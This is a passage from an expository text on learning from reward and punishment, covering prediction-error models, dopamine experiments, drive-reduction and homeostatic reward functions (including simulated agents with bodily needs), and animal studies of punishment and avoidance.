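By trial 16 the noise has a strength of 0.997. When a light is added, the combined expectation is still 0.997, so the surprise is 0.003 and the light gains 0.3 × 0.003, or about 0.001. After eight trials its strength is still below 0.002. For the control rats, both signals start at 0 and gain 0.30 each on the first trial. The combined expectation is then 0.60, so each gains another 0.12 on the second. After eight trials the light has a strength of about 0.50. If a stronger shock raises λ to 2 when the light first appears, the surprise for the blocked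 rats rises to about 1 and the light gains 0.30 on that trial.

Blocking occurs in the model because surprise depends on the summed strength of all the signals present. If each signal had its own separate surprise, the light would gain strength however well the noise predicted the shock. The sum also leads to a less intuitive prediction about two signals that are trained separately until each has a strength of 1, then presented together with the usual outcome. The animal expects 2 and gets 1, so both signals should lose strength even though the outcome has never failed to arrive. Rescorla reported this effect in 1970.

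The rule has known faults. It treats extinction as unlearning, yet an extinguished response often returns after a rest. It also explains blocking entirely by the outcome losing effectiveness. Pearce and Hall (1980) discuss another family of theories, in which the signal loses effectiveness instead.

A bigger problem is that the rule treats a whole trial as one moment, so it gets tokens wrong. When Moos lifted the handle, he got a chip but no grape. If the chip already had a strength of 1, the surprise on that trial was 0 − 1 = −1, and according to the rule the handle should have become a signal that no food was coming.

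### Predicting a later prediction

Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton developed with Andrew Barto, solves this by calculating a surprise at every moment. An animal that gets a chip has received no food, but its prospects have improved. The error, written δ (delta), counts both:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V(now) is the value of the state the learner was in, V(next) is the value of the state it has just entered, and γ is the discount factor. After each step, the learner adds a fixed fraction of δ to V(now).

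Take a monkey that sees a light, waits a moment and then gets a drop of juice worth 10. Let γ be 0.9 and let the learner correct each value by half the error. The light comes on at irregular times, so nothing before it predicts it and the value of the time before it stays at 0. These are the errors at each point:

| Trial | When the light comes on | When the delay begins | When the juice arrives |
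|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| After many trials | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |

On the first trial only the juice is unexpected, and it raises the value of the delay from 0 to 5. On the second trial the start of the delay also produces a positive error, 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and half of that is added to the value of the light. On the third trial the light produces a positive error too. Eventually the delay is worth 10 and the light 9, and the error has moved entirely from the juice to the light. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error at that moment is 0 − 10 = −10.

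This also explains how a chip can reward work. If the appearance of a light or chip produces a positive error, that error can strengthen the action that made it appear, so the learner needs no separate mechanism for secondary reinforcers. *How common is a common error term?* supports this with an experiment on rats. Blocking experiments usually use a signal that came directly before a shock, but in this one a noise had gained its strength only from another signal. The noise still blocked learning about a light when the two came before a shock together. An expectation learned from another signal therefore reduced what the rats learned from the shock itself, as it would if learned and hardwired outcomes fed into the same error.

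### Dopamine

In the late 1980s and the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz's laboratory recorded the activity of dopamine-releasing neurons in monkeys' brains. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that the recordings closely matched the temporal-difference error. An unexpected drop of juice produced a burst of activity. Once the monkey had learned that a signal predicted the juice, the burst came at the signal and the juice produced little response. If the juice didn't come, activity fell below its usual level around the time it was due. The first two patterns correspond to the first and last rows of the table, and the third corresponds to the case of the missing juice.

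The match isn't perfect, because dopamine neurons fire only a few times a second at rest, so their firing rate can fall much less for an error of −10 than it can rise for one of +10. For years it was unclear whether the burst moved back gradually through the delay, as in the middle rows of the table, or shrank at the reward while growing at the signal. Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues found a gradual shift in mice in 2022.

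Dopamine neurons also show blocking. Pascale Waelti, Anthony Dickinson and Schultz ran Kamin's design on monkeys in 2001, using juice as the reward. A control picture produced a burst of dopamine activity, but the blocked picture produced little, even though juice had followed both pictures equally often.

Recordings cannot show that dopamine causes learning. To test this, experimenters can make dopamine neurons sensitive to light and then change their activity directly. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues (2013) trained rats with one signal for sugar water, then added a second. Because the first signal already predicted the sugar, the rats should have learned little about the second, but they did learn about it when the experimenters triggered a dopamine burst as the sugar arrived. Chun Yun Chang and colleagues (2016) briefly silenced dopamine neurons while rats received an expected reward.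 The rats later responded less to the signal for that reward, as if it had been disappointing.

Barto describes another test, in which Vivek Athalye and colleagues (2018) monitored groups of neurons in mice and triggered dopamine release whenever the neurons produced a chosen pattern of activity. The pattern became more frequent, so the law of effect appears to apply to brain activity too.

The artificial burst in the Steinberg experiment might simply have felt to the rat like extra sugar. Extra reward would also undo blocking, just as Kamin's stronger shock did, so the burst could have acted as a reward and not an error. To avoid this problem, Étienne Maes and colleagues (2020) silenced dopamine at the start of a signal that rats had already learned. If the burst that normally occurs then is the rat's prediction, silencing it should leave the reward unpredicted and prevent blocking. If the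 burst is an error, blocking should still occur, but the signal should no longer be able to give value to an earlier signal. They found the second result. This is stronger evidence for temporal-difference learning than the recordings are, because the two interpretations of the burst predicted opposite results.

### Looking backwards from the reward

In 2019 Barto wrote that nearly all researchers accepted dopamine bursts as reward prediction errors. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed a serious alternative, in which animals learn mainly by looking back from a reward to what came before it. Dopamine would then mark events whose causes are worth learning.

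How often a signal precedes a reward can differ greatly from how often the reward follows the signal. Suppose a bell rings before all 10 of a mouse's meals and another 30 times without food. The backward figure is 100%, because the bell came before every meal, but the forward figure is only 25%, because food followed 10 of the 40 bells. An animal that has learned the backward figure can work out the forward one if it also knows how common bells and meals are: 100% × 10/40 = 25%. In ANCCR, the model of Jeong and colleagues, the animal stores the backward relation and corrects it for how often the signal occurs anyway.

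Jeong and colleagues tested the new model by measuring dopamine release in mice. In one experiment, they gave the mice drops of sugar solution at random times with no signal. The dopamine response to the sugar grew with experience, as the model predicts. A prediction error should instead have stayed about the same, or shrunk as the mice came to expect sugar in that place.

The newest evidence shows that mice need fewer pairings of a cue and a reward when the rewards are further apart. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a quarter-second tone. One group had a minute between trials and got 50 pairings a day, while the other had ten minutes and got 6. The first group needed an average of 94 pairings to learn, and the second needed 8.8. Both groups therefore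 learned in about an hour and a half of training, even though the second had about a tenth as many pairings in that time. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 pairings in the first group and 3.6 in the second. Learning about shocks followed the same pattern.

Standard temporal-difference learning does not predict this, because with a fixed learning rate animals should learn far more from 50 pairings than from 6. Making the learning rate proportional to the gap between rewards would fit the result, but nothing in the theory explains why it should be proportional. ANCCR does offer an explanation. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* explains that in this model, the memory connecting a reward to earlier events fades more slowly when rewards are further apart. The result is a problem for the usual learning rule, but it doesn't by itself show that dopamine doesn't signal prediction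 errors, since a brain could calculate errors and adjust how much it learns from each one. Jeong also co-authored the study, so this is not evidence from an independent group.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Lechen Qian and colleagues, who weakened the link between a signal and reward by giving mice extra rewards that the signal didn't predict. Some mice got the extra rewards without warning, and others got them after a different signal. The mice's response to the original signal fell more when the extra rewards came without warning. If mice learned by looking back from rewards to what preceded them, the response should have fallen equally in both groups, because the original signal preceded the same reduced share of rewards in each. Qian and colleagues concluded that animals learn forward predictions, from signal to reward.

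*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* argues that this conclusion is premature because mice may treat two signals for the same reward as partly interchangeable. If so, every reward in the second group still followed a signal, which would protect the original one. This explanation is possible, but it makes the backward theory harder to test unless someone measures how much the mice confuse the two signals.

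Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024) propose a third view in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*. They argue that learning depends on how much information a signal gives about when the reward will come, and that dopamine release reflects this too. As of 2026, no theory explains all the findings. Temporal-difference learning best explains the silencing experiments of Étienne Maes and colleagues, and the backward theory best explains the effect of spacing. All sides accept that dopamine is involved in learning from reward, but they disagree about what it calculates. Dopamine also affects how strongly an animal wants a reward, which is separate from learning to predict one.

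### The number the rule starts from

Every error in the monkey's table follows from the juice's value of 10, which the learning rule doesn't supply. If the value were −10, the same arithmetic would teach the learner to dread the light, and if it were 0, it would teach nothing, however often light and juice occurred together. The corresponding number in the Rescorla–Wagner rule is λ. The backward theory also needs such a number, because an animal cannot look back from a reward until something has marked the event as important.

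If a dopamine burst signals the difference between reward and expectation, the neurons that produce it must already receive information about the reward. Some other part of the animal has to register that the liquid on its tongue is juice and that juice is good. A designer who copied the dopamine system exactly into a machine would still have to decide what to use as its reward input.

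## Hunger: reward that depends on the state of the body

In 1943 the American psychologist Clark Hull proposed that an event is rewarding because it reduces a drive. In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) explain that a need is a departure of the body from its best condition, such as a shortage of water, and a drive is the process that turns the need into motivation to act on it. On this theory, food rewards a hungry rat because eating makes the rat less hungry, and the same food should not reward a rat that has just eaten its fill.

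Hull's theory also seemed to offer a way to avoid the circularity of the law of effect, because a physiologist can measure how dehydrated a rat is without first finding out what it will work for. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes Hull's theory as the dominant theory of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s.

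If Hull was right, a substance that meets no need should not be rewarding, and food should be rewarding even when the animal never tastes it. Experimenters had tested both predictions by 1952.

### Sweetness without calories

Saccharin passes through a rat's body unchanged and provides no energy. Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby reported in 1950 that hungry rats nevertheless preferred a saccharin solution to water and would learn a task to get it. The saccharin did not reduce the rats' need for food, so by Hull's account it should not have rewarded them.

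Sheffield and Roby concluded that sweet taste is a primary reinforcer, because their hungry rats kept working for saccharin. A supporter of Hull could reply that sweetness is only a secondary reinforcer. Rats first taste it in their mother's milk, where it comes with calories, so it might have gained its value as a poker chip does for a chimpanzee. But then the rats would probably have lost interest in saccharin, as Wolfe's chimpanzees lost interest in worthless brass slugs within days.

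Later work suggests that sweetness is rewarding, but less so than that. In *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*, Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues (2012) found that sweetness alone made animals choose a solution and drink more of it. But it was a much poorer reinforcer than sugar, and animals worked harder over time only for sugar.

Rats can prefer saccharin to sugar even when they most need energy. In 1967 Elliot Valenstein found that well-fed rats preferred a 3% glucose solution to a saccharin solution, but preferred the saccharin during 30 days on short rations. Drive reduction predicts that hungry rats should prefer the glucose. Not every experiment finds a preference for saccharin in hungry rats, but when it occurs, the rats may starve unnecessarily.

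### Milk in the mouth and milk in the stomach

Neal Miller, who had worked with Hull at Yale, tested the other prediction with Marion Kessen in 1952. They ran hungry rats in a T-shaped maze and delivered milk through a tube straight into a rat's stomach when it chose the correct side. The rats learned to choose that side, so food can be a reward without being tasted. Rats that drank the milk learned faster.

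Taste may have added a reward of its own, but Hull's theory could also explain the result if milk reduces hunger more quickly when a rat drinks it. Martin Kohn had given rats 14 millilitres of milk by mouth, the same amount by stomach tube, or salt water by tube, then measured how fast they worked for food. Milk by tube reduced hunger more than salt water did, and milk by mouth reduced it further. Another experiment found the same pattern by measuring how much milk the rats drank afterwards.

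This keeps the idea of drive reduction but changes what it means. The two groups had taken in the same calories, so the milk had met their bodily need equally. If drinking reduced the drive more, the drive must depend partly on signals from the mouth, and a physiologist can no longer determine it from the state of the body alone.

Keramati and Gutkin cite Miller and Kessen for the claim that food delivered to the stomach is, in some cases, not rewarding. Miller and Kessen's rats did learn, so their experiment does not support a claim that strong. David McFarland's 1969 experiment with thirsty birds is a better example. The birds first learned to peck a green key for water. McFarland then disconnected that key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth for one group and directly to the stomach for another. The first group switched to the yellow key until they had drunk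 enough, but the second group never switched. Water in the stomach did still end thirst. When McFarland divided the water between the two routes in different proportions, the birds stopped after the same total amount.

Animals seem to learn to prefer a flavour paired with food in the stomach more readily than they learn to press a lever for that food. *Ingestive Classics*, a series from the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior, describes how G. L. Holman's rats would not press a lever for stomach infusions alone but came to prefer a flavour that accompanied them. In 1988 Anthony Sclafani and Jeffrey Nissenbaum gave rats a flavoured drink and pumped carbohydrate into their stomachs as they drank. The rats came to choose that flavour 96% of the time, and still preferred it after the infusions stopped. They had unlimited food throughout, so they had no obvious shortage to correct. The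 result supports the idea that digestion is rewarding, but not Hull's explanation that the reward comes from correcting a shortage.

### Which reward comes first?

Weber, Yee and colleagues (2025) argue in *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning* that the primary reward from food, the signal that sustains reinforcement, arises inside the body during digestion, without reaching awareness. In their view, earlier signals such as taste are secondary or proxy rewards that help the animal learn quickly and plan ahead.

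Timing is one good reason to use taste as a proxy for nutrition. An animal tastes food while eating it, but digestion takes much longer than the few seconds of delay that severely slowed learning in Grice's rats.

The flavour experiments support Weber and colleagues, and so does the finding that sweetness without calories becomes less rewarding. In 2008 Ivan de Araujo and colleagues found that mice genetically unable to taste sweetness still came to prefer sugar water to plain water. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin also point to a 2022 study in which mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated them better.

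The saccharin rats are harder to explain this way, because a proxy for nutrients should eventually stop working if nutrients never follow it. Perhaps evolution fixed part of the value of sweetness so firmly that experience can reduce it but not remove it. Sweetness would then be a primary reinforcer for the individual rat, even though it evolved as a proxy. Part of the disagreement is about the word "primary", which Weber and colleagues use for the signal that tracks what the body needs, and psychologists traditionally use for anything that reinforces behavior without training.

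### Hunger in the brain

If eating is rewarding because it reduces hunger, hunger should be unpleasant, and relief from it should work as negative reinforcement. Betley, Xu and colleagues tested this in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015) by studying AGRP neurons, a group of cells in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain. These cells become active when the body is short of energy, and switching them on makes even a well-fed mouse eat within minutes.

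Betley and colleagues gave well-fed mice two calorie-free gels with different flavours and used light to activate their hunger neurons while they ate one of the gels. The mice came to like that flavour less. In hungry mice, the experimenters silenced the neurons with a drug, and the mice came to prefer the flavour they had eaten while the neurons were silenced. Hungry mice also spent more time in a chamber where their hunger neurons had been silenced, although it contained no food. Well-fed mice didn't, presumably because they had little hunger to remove.

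The effect was mild. When the experimenters activated the neurons after mice had tasted something new, the mice did not learn to avoid the taste, as they would have after nausea. Activating the neurons on one side of a box did not reliably make mice avoid that side either. They began to avoid it only when they could move freely and the stimulation started each time they entered it.

The most serious problem for Hull is that the experimenters could not train mice to turn off their hunger neurons by pressing a lever or poking their noses into a hole. They tried with both well-fed mice whose neurons they had activated and hungry mice. If a fall in drive reinforces actions, this should have been among the easiest things to teach.

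A fall in the activity of these neurons still seems to matter when animals work for food. Betley and colleagues took mice that had already learned to press a lever for food, fed them well and activated their hunger neurons throughout each session, so eating could not lower the neurons' activity. At first the mice pressed as much as hungry mice did. Over 15 sessions, their pressing dropped nearly to the level of well-fed mice without stimulation, although they still ate freely available food.

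Normally the neurons begin to quieten before the first bite of food. In hungry mice, activity fell in 106 of 110 neurons when food arrived. A pellet that the mice could see but not reach had almost the same effect. A wooden block reduced activity too, but only until the mouse touched it. The neurons also came to respond to a light and sound that preceded food. Activity stayed low only if the mouse went on to eat something nutritious.

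A mouse keeps eating after its hunger neurons have gone quiet. Chen and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (2016). They activated the neurons before any food was available, stopped, and then fed the mice. The mice came to prefer the foods and flavours that followed the stimulation, and a single trial was enough to make them overeat a food later. Activity in these neurons seems to make food more rewarding for a while after the activity stops.

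The two sets of results are compatible if hunger is unpleasant without food and makes food better once it arrives. *Obesity*, a review from 2021, suggests something similar but treats the question as unsettled. Thirst may fit Hull's account more closely. Mice also avoided places where Betley and colleagues activated thirst neurons, and *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement* concludes that the animals drink for relief.

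### Wanting salt for the first time

Laboratory rats get plenty of salt in their food, so they normally never lack it. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) used this to test whether an animal must experience a need before it can act on it.

Researchers taught rats that when a metal lever came out of the wall with a certain sound, a tube would squirt salt water into their mouths. The water was about three times as salty as the sea. The rats found it disgusting, and soon turned away whenever the lever appeared. Some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever signaled sugar water, and the rats approached that lever and nibbled it. A third lever was followed by nothing.

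After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with drugs that produce the bodily signals of severe salt shortage. The next day they presented the salt lever without delivering any salt water. The rats immediately went to the lever and sniffed, grabbed and nibbled it, although they had only ever found this salt water disgusting. Their interest in the other two levers didn't increase, so the drugs had not simply made them more excitable. After several days with free access to salt, the rats partly returned to avoiding the salt lever.

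A learner that stores one value for each signal cannot do this, because the lever's stored value would have been negative. Recalling the value of salt water would not have helped either, because that was also negative. The rats must have combined their memory that the lever meant salt with a new bodily state, using a rule they had not learned. In effect, they could consult part of their reward function before collecting the reward, which the standard artificial learner cannot do.

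Rats do not always adjust so quickly to a change in their bodily state. In experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the experimenters later made them thirsty instead, they pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had already drunk sugar water while thirsty favoured the lever. Unlike in the devaluation experiments, the experimenters had done nothing to the food, and the other rats seemed not to know how thirst changed the value of the two rewards.

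*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* suggests that the results differ because the outcome was nearer in the salt experiment. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the salt water came as soon as the lever went back in. The thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. On this view, the innate circuits that track what the body needs receive only short-range predictions, such as "salt is about to arrive", and steps further from the outcome depend on stored values. An observation by Balleine supports this. Rats that had learned to work for food while hungry still pressed the lever often when full, but they rarely went on to open the flap.

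### Drive as a distance

Keramati and Gutkin turned Hull's theory into a reward function that a computer can use. They describe the body by a list of quantities, such as blood sugar, water and temperature, each with an ideal value or set point. The drive D is the body's overall distance from its set points, and the reward for any event is the fall in that distance:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

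reward = D(before) − D(after)

Here h₁ is the current level of the first quantity and h₁* is its set point. The numbers n and m control the shape of the function. If food is the only need and n is twice m, the drive is the square of the deficit. A meal that supplies 10 units of energy then has a different value depending on how hungry the animal is:

| Deficit before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
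|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,600 | 900 | 700 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | −100 |

The last meal is a punishment because it takes the animal 10 units past its set point. The same rule reproduces the change of sign in the salt experiment, since extra salt is bad for a rat at its set point and good for one well below it. But to approach the lever at once, the rat must also apply the rule to the salt it expects, because a value stored during training would still be negative.

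Needs can also interfere with each other. With n = 4 and m = 2, an animal that lacks 30 units of food and no water gets a reward of 900 − 400 = 500 from the meal. If it also lacks 40 units of water, the drive falls only from about 1,836 to 1,649, so the same meal gives a reward of 187. Real animals show this kind of competition. For example, hunger reduces sexual behaviour, and a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

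The function also makes an animal cautious. At a deficit of 20, a guaranteed meal of 10 units is worth 400 − 100 = 300. An even chance of 20 units or nothing provides the same food on average but is worth only half of 400, or 200. This prediction of caution is less realistic at the extremes. In 1980 Thomas Caraco and colleagues reported that small birds chose to gamble when the safe option would not have covered their energy needs.

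### Why a stable body earns the most reward

Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent with this reward function gets the most reward by keeping its body as close as possible to the set points. Suppose that the drive starts at D₀, passes through D₁, D₂ and so on, and ends at 0. Each reward is the fall in drive at that step, so the discounted sum of rewards is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …
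= D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The final bracket sums the body's distance from its set points over time, giving later moments less weight. The agent's actions don't affect D₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so the plan that earns the most reward also makes this sum smallest.

For example, suppose an agent has a deficit of 20, two meals of 10 units and γ = 0.9. If it eats both meals straight away, one per step, it earns 300 + (0.9 × 100) = 390. If it waits one step first, it earns 0 + (0.9 × 300) + (0.81 × 100) = 351. Without discounting, it earns 400 however long it waits to eat. The proof therefore requires γ to be less than 1. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this may be why animals discount future rewards.

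Their proof covers routes that end at the set point. The same algebra works for a life with no fixed end, as long as the drive stays bounded, but death then has no special weight, because an agent that dies with a given deficit gets the same total reward as one that stays at that deficit forever. A designer who wants the agent to avoid death more strongly has to make the drive rise steeply near the fatal limits or add a separate penalty for dying.

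The agent cannot gain by starving itself to make its meals more rewarding. Letting its deficit grow from 10 to 40 gives a total reward of −1,500, and the three meals that bring it back to 10 give 700 + 500 + 300 = 1,500. With discounting, the overall total is negative because the penalty comes first. Some earlier models calculated reward by multiplying the size of a meal by the current deficit. In those models, eating at a deficit of 40 gives four times as much reward as eating at a deficit of 10, and getting hungry carries no penalty, so the agent does better by staying hungry.

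The proof follows from how Keramati and Gutkin define reward, so it is not evidence that animals have such a reward function. It also does not guarantee that a learner will find the best plan. But the model avoids two old objections to Hull. Money and signals for food reduce no drive, but a learner that predicts future reward will value them. Animals also eat, drink and shiver before they have any deficit, which makes sense if they act to reduce future deviations as well as present ones.

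Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature. When experimenters gave rats a signal before each daily alcohol injection, the drop in temperature shrank over eight days. On the ninth day they gave the signal without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals also learned to warm up in advance, because doing so reduced their total deviation from normal temperature.

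### Estimating a meal by its taste

An animal cannot calculate how much a meal will reduce its drive until it knows what the meal contains. Keramati and Gutkin assume that it estimates this from taste and smell. The reward then comes as soon as the food is in the mouth, which agrees with the immediate response of dopamine neurons. In the model, saccharin is rewarding because its taste leads the animal to overestimate how much energy it contains. The model also predicts that water piped into the stomach will end thirst without rewarding the action that delivered it, as with McFarland's birds. This last prediction is too strong, since Miller and Kessen's rats did learn from milk they could not taste.

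The link between reward and stability now holds only if the estimates are right on average. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus for very tasty food that doesn't depend on need. A bonus of 150 raises the value of the 10-unit meal to a full animal from −100 to 50, so the animal keeps eating. In their simulations, agents given such food settled above the set point. The model reproduces overeating but does not explain it, because the modellers chose the size of the bonus.

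In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) simulated rats that started with an innate estimate of what a salty taste would do for the body and corrected it a little after each drink. When short of sodium, the simulated rats learned to choose sodium chloride over potassium chloride, as real rats do. They chose lithium chloride as often as sodium chloride, as real rats also do, although lithium does not relieve a sodium shortage and experimenters use it to make animals sick.

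The potassium result is weak evidence, because Duriez and colleagues adjusted the model until its preference matched the rats'. They did not fit the lithium result this way, but they assumed that sodium and lithium taste alike to an inexperienced rat. The same simulated rats also reproduced how dopamine responses to sodium grow with deprivation and shrink as the need is met, which is a more useful finding.

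### Agents with bodies to look after

In most reinforcement learning, the designer chooses a task and rewards the agent for doing it. A homeostatic agent is instead rewarded according to the state of its own simulated body, and has to learn which tasks are worth doing. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-legged agent that needs two nutrients, red and blue. It lives in a walled arena with ten red and ten blue food balls, and controls the motors of its eight joints 20 times a second. Both nutrient levels fall steadily, and eating a ball raises the matching level by 0.1, enough for about 33 seconds. The agent dies if either level goes more than 1 unit above or below its set point.

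The reward was 100 times the fall in squared distance between the agent's nutrient levels and their set points. To make training easier, Yoshida and colleagues also subtracted small penalties for tilting the body and using the motors. The agents got no separate reward for walking or approaching food, but they learned to do both, and they chose whichever colour of food supplied the nutrient they lacked.

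Yoshida and colleagues then tested the trained agents on unbalanced diets, in which every ball contained the same mixture. Biologists use this test to find out how animals compromise between eating too much of one nutrient and too little of another. By changing only the simulated metabolism, the researchers reproduced three patterns of compromise seen in locusts.

Like the rats with saccharin, the agents in these tests could be misled by a cue that no longer indicated what they needed. During training, blue balls had always contained the blue nutrient. When the test balls contained mostly red nutrient, agents that were short of blue kept collecting blue balls and took in far too much red. They could not correct the mistake because their learning was switched off during the tests.

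Some agents did not survive the tests, which lasted 8,000 steps, or under seven minutes of simulated time. Yoshida and colleagues calculated their results only from the survivors. The published patterns therefore show how successful agents eat, but are weaker evidence of how reliably this kind of reward keeps an agent alive.

Keramati and Gutkin had tested safety in a simpler environment. Their agent could move its internal state up or down by one unit at a time and had to learn which direction was better. It started 30 units from the set point, and in a million steps it never went beyond 40. Each step away from the set point was slightly punishing, so the agent learned to turn back long before it reached a dangerous state. This works when harm builds up gradually, but it would not protect an agent from a poison or a cliff, where the first mistake can be fatal.

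One learner could handle all of a body's needs, or each need could have its own learner. Zack Dulberg and colleagues (2023) took the second approach and let the learners compete to choose the next action. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin report that this was more efficient in complex environments than combining the needs into a single reward. They also report that homeostatic reward worked in a physical robot in a 2024 study by Naoto Yoshida, Hoshinori Kanazawa and Yasuo Kuniyoshi. A household robot's needs might be battery charge and temperature, which it would have to balance against the housework.

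Not every reward has an obvious set point. Keramati and Gutkin leave out social rewards and novelty, and an animal that explores when it is fed, warm and safe is hard to describe as reducing a drive. Even where set points exist, someone has to decide how much each one matters. Yoshida and colleagues varied these weights, giving the blue nutrient up to 16 times the weight of the red. As the blue nutrient's weight increased, the agents controlled their blue level at the expense of the red, and eventually behaved almost as if they didn't need the red nutrient.

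## Pain: punishment, escape and avoidance

In a simple artificial learner, punishment is negative reward, and the same rule handles both. Thorndike's 1911 law of effect was also symmetric: satisfaction strengthened the connection between a situation and a response, and discomfort weakened it. By 1931 he had given up the claim about discomfort. *Punishment* (Solomon, 1964) quotes Thorndike's new position that an unpleasant result does not generally weaken the connection, but changes behaviour indirectly, for example by making the animal jump back or teaching it to fear an object.

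Estes (1967), in *Outline of a Theory of Punishment*, found it hard to see why evolution would have produced different mechanisms for learning from good and bad results. He also noted that nearly all the evidence for Thorndike's view came from punishments that didn't hurt, usually just a signal that an answer was wrong.

### Punishing a rat for pressing a lever

Skinner's 1938 experiment seemed to support Thorndike. He trained rats to press a lever for food, then stopped the food. For some rats, the lever also slapped their paws when they pressed it. These rats slowed down at first but later pressed faster than the unpunished rats, and they had made about as many presses in total by the time they stopped pressing. Skinner concluded that punishment suppresses behaviour only temporarily, and he allowed no punishment in the ideal community of his novel *Walden Two* (1948).

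In 1944 Estes reported similar experiments with electric shock, which suppressed pressing much more strongly. In one experiment, he stopped the food and for 40 minutes gave some rats a shock for every press. On the next four days, the rats had an hour a day with neither food nor shock. The punished rats gradually returned to the level of the unpunished ones. Another punished group rose above that level, but those rats had practiced with food for five hours and the unpunished rats for only one, so the comparison isn't fair.

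A learner with a single value for the lever cannot recover in this way. Its value falls below zero during the shocks and then climbs back towards zero, while an unpunished learner's value falls towards zero from above, so the two should never cross. Suppose instead that the rat learns separately about food and shock, and that each press without food reduces its expectation of food by a tenth. An unpunished rat that presses 20 times in the first session ends it with 12% of its original expectation. A frightened rat that presses only 5 times keeps 59%, so once its fear fades it should press more than the unpunished rat. This would also explain why Skinner's two groups made the same number of presses in the end.

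Estes found evidence that fear was a separate part of punishment's effect. After punishing rats for ten minutes, he put some of them back in their boxes for two hours with the levers removed. When the levers returned, their pressing recovered much faster than that of rats that had stayed out of the boxes. He also found that shocks suppressed pressing even when they did not depend on what the rat was doing.

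*Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment* describes a rival explanation by Nathan Azrin and William Holz, who suggested that the shock had become a signal. The rats had received shocks only while food was unavailable, so they could have taken the end of the shocks as a sign that food was available again.

In 1966 Azrin and Holz reviewed the research on punishment and found that it can suppress behaviour strongly and for a long time. It works best when it is intense and immediately follows every instance of the act. Solomon had come to a similar conclusion about intensity. As experimenters raise the shock from about 0.1 to 4 milliamps, it goes from only alerting the animal to suppressing the behaviour temporarily, then partially, and finally completely. A shock that starts weak and increases slowly has less effect than one strong from the beginning.

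The effect of punishment also depends on whether the animal has another way to get what it wants. John Whiting and O. H. Mowrer (1943) punished rats for taking one route to food and then opened another. The rats never went back to the old route. In many of the experiments in which punishment had only temporary effects, the animal had to risk the shock or go hungry.

The recovery of behavior after punishment stops is weak evidence that punishment differs from reward. Epstein (1985), in *Positive Side Effects of Reinforcement*, notes that a single reward also has only a temporary effect. Animals gradually stop pressing a lever for food when the food stops, but researchers don't take this to mean that food is a poor reinforcer.

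The effects of strong punishment may last longer partly because they keep the animal from discovering that the punishment has ended. Suppose a rat presses a lever for food worth 10, and each press also delivers a shock. If the shock is worth −4, a press is worth 6, so the rat keeps pressing and soon notices when the shocks stop. If the shock is worth −12, a press is worth −2, while doing nothing is worth 0. The rat may then never press again, even after the experimenter has disconnected the shock.

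Punishment easily stops an animal from eating, which surprised Solomon because eating is essential to survival. Moderate shocks during meals can make dogs and cats starve themselves. In his laboratory, puppies swatted with a newspaper for eating horsemeat and rewarded for eating pellets would starve when they had only horsemeat. The effect of a shock depends heavily on when it comes. A cat shocked while eating becomes afraid to eat, but if the shock comes first and signals that food is available, the cat may start eating within five seconds.

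### An act that makes nothing happen

Solomon describes a rat in a six-foot alley with an electrified floor. If the shock starts when a gate opens and lasts until the rat reaches the far end, the rat learns to run to escape it. If the experimenter waits five seconds after opening the gate before turning on the shock, the rat usually learns to run soon enough to avoid it. Escape is clearly negative reinforcement, because running ends the pain. But a rat that runs in time feels no shock before or after it runs, so it is less obvious what reinforces the running.

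In the early 1950s Solomon and Lyman Wynne studied dogs in a shuttle box, which has two compartments separated by a barrier. Ten seconds after a signal, the dog got a severe shock unless it had jumped the barrier. Most dogs needed only a few shocks before they jumped in time. After the experimenters turned off the shock permanently, many dogs kept jumping for hundreds of trials.

In 1947 Mowrer had proposed an explanation now known as two-factor theory. The animal first learns to fear the warning signal, through classical conditioning. It then learns, through instrumental conditioning, to do whatever ends the signal, because this reduces its fear. On this account, the jump is reinforced by the relief from fear that the dog feels, not by the absence of a shock.

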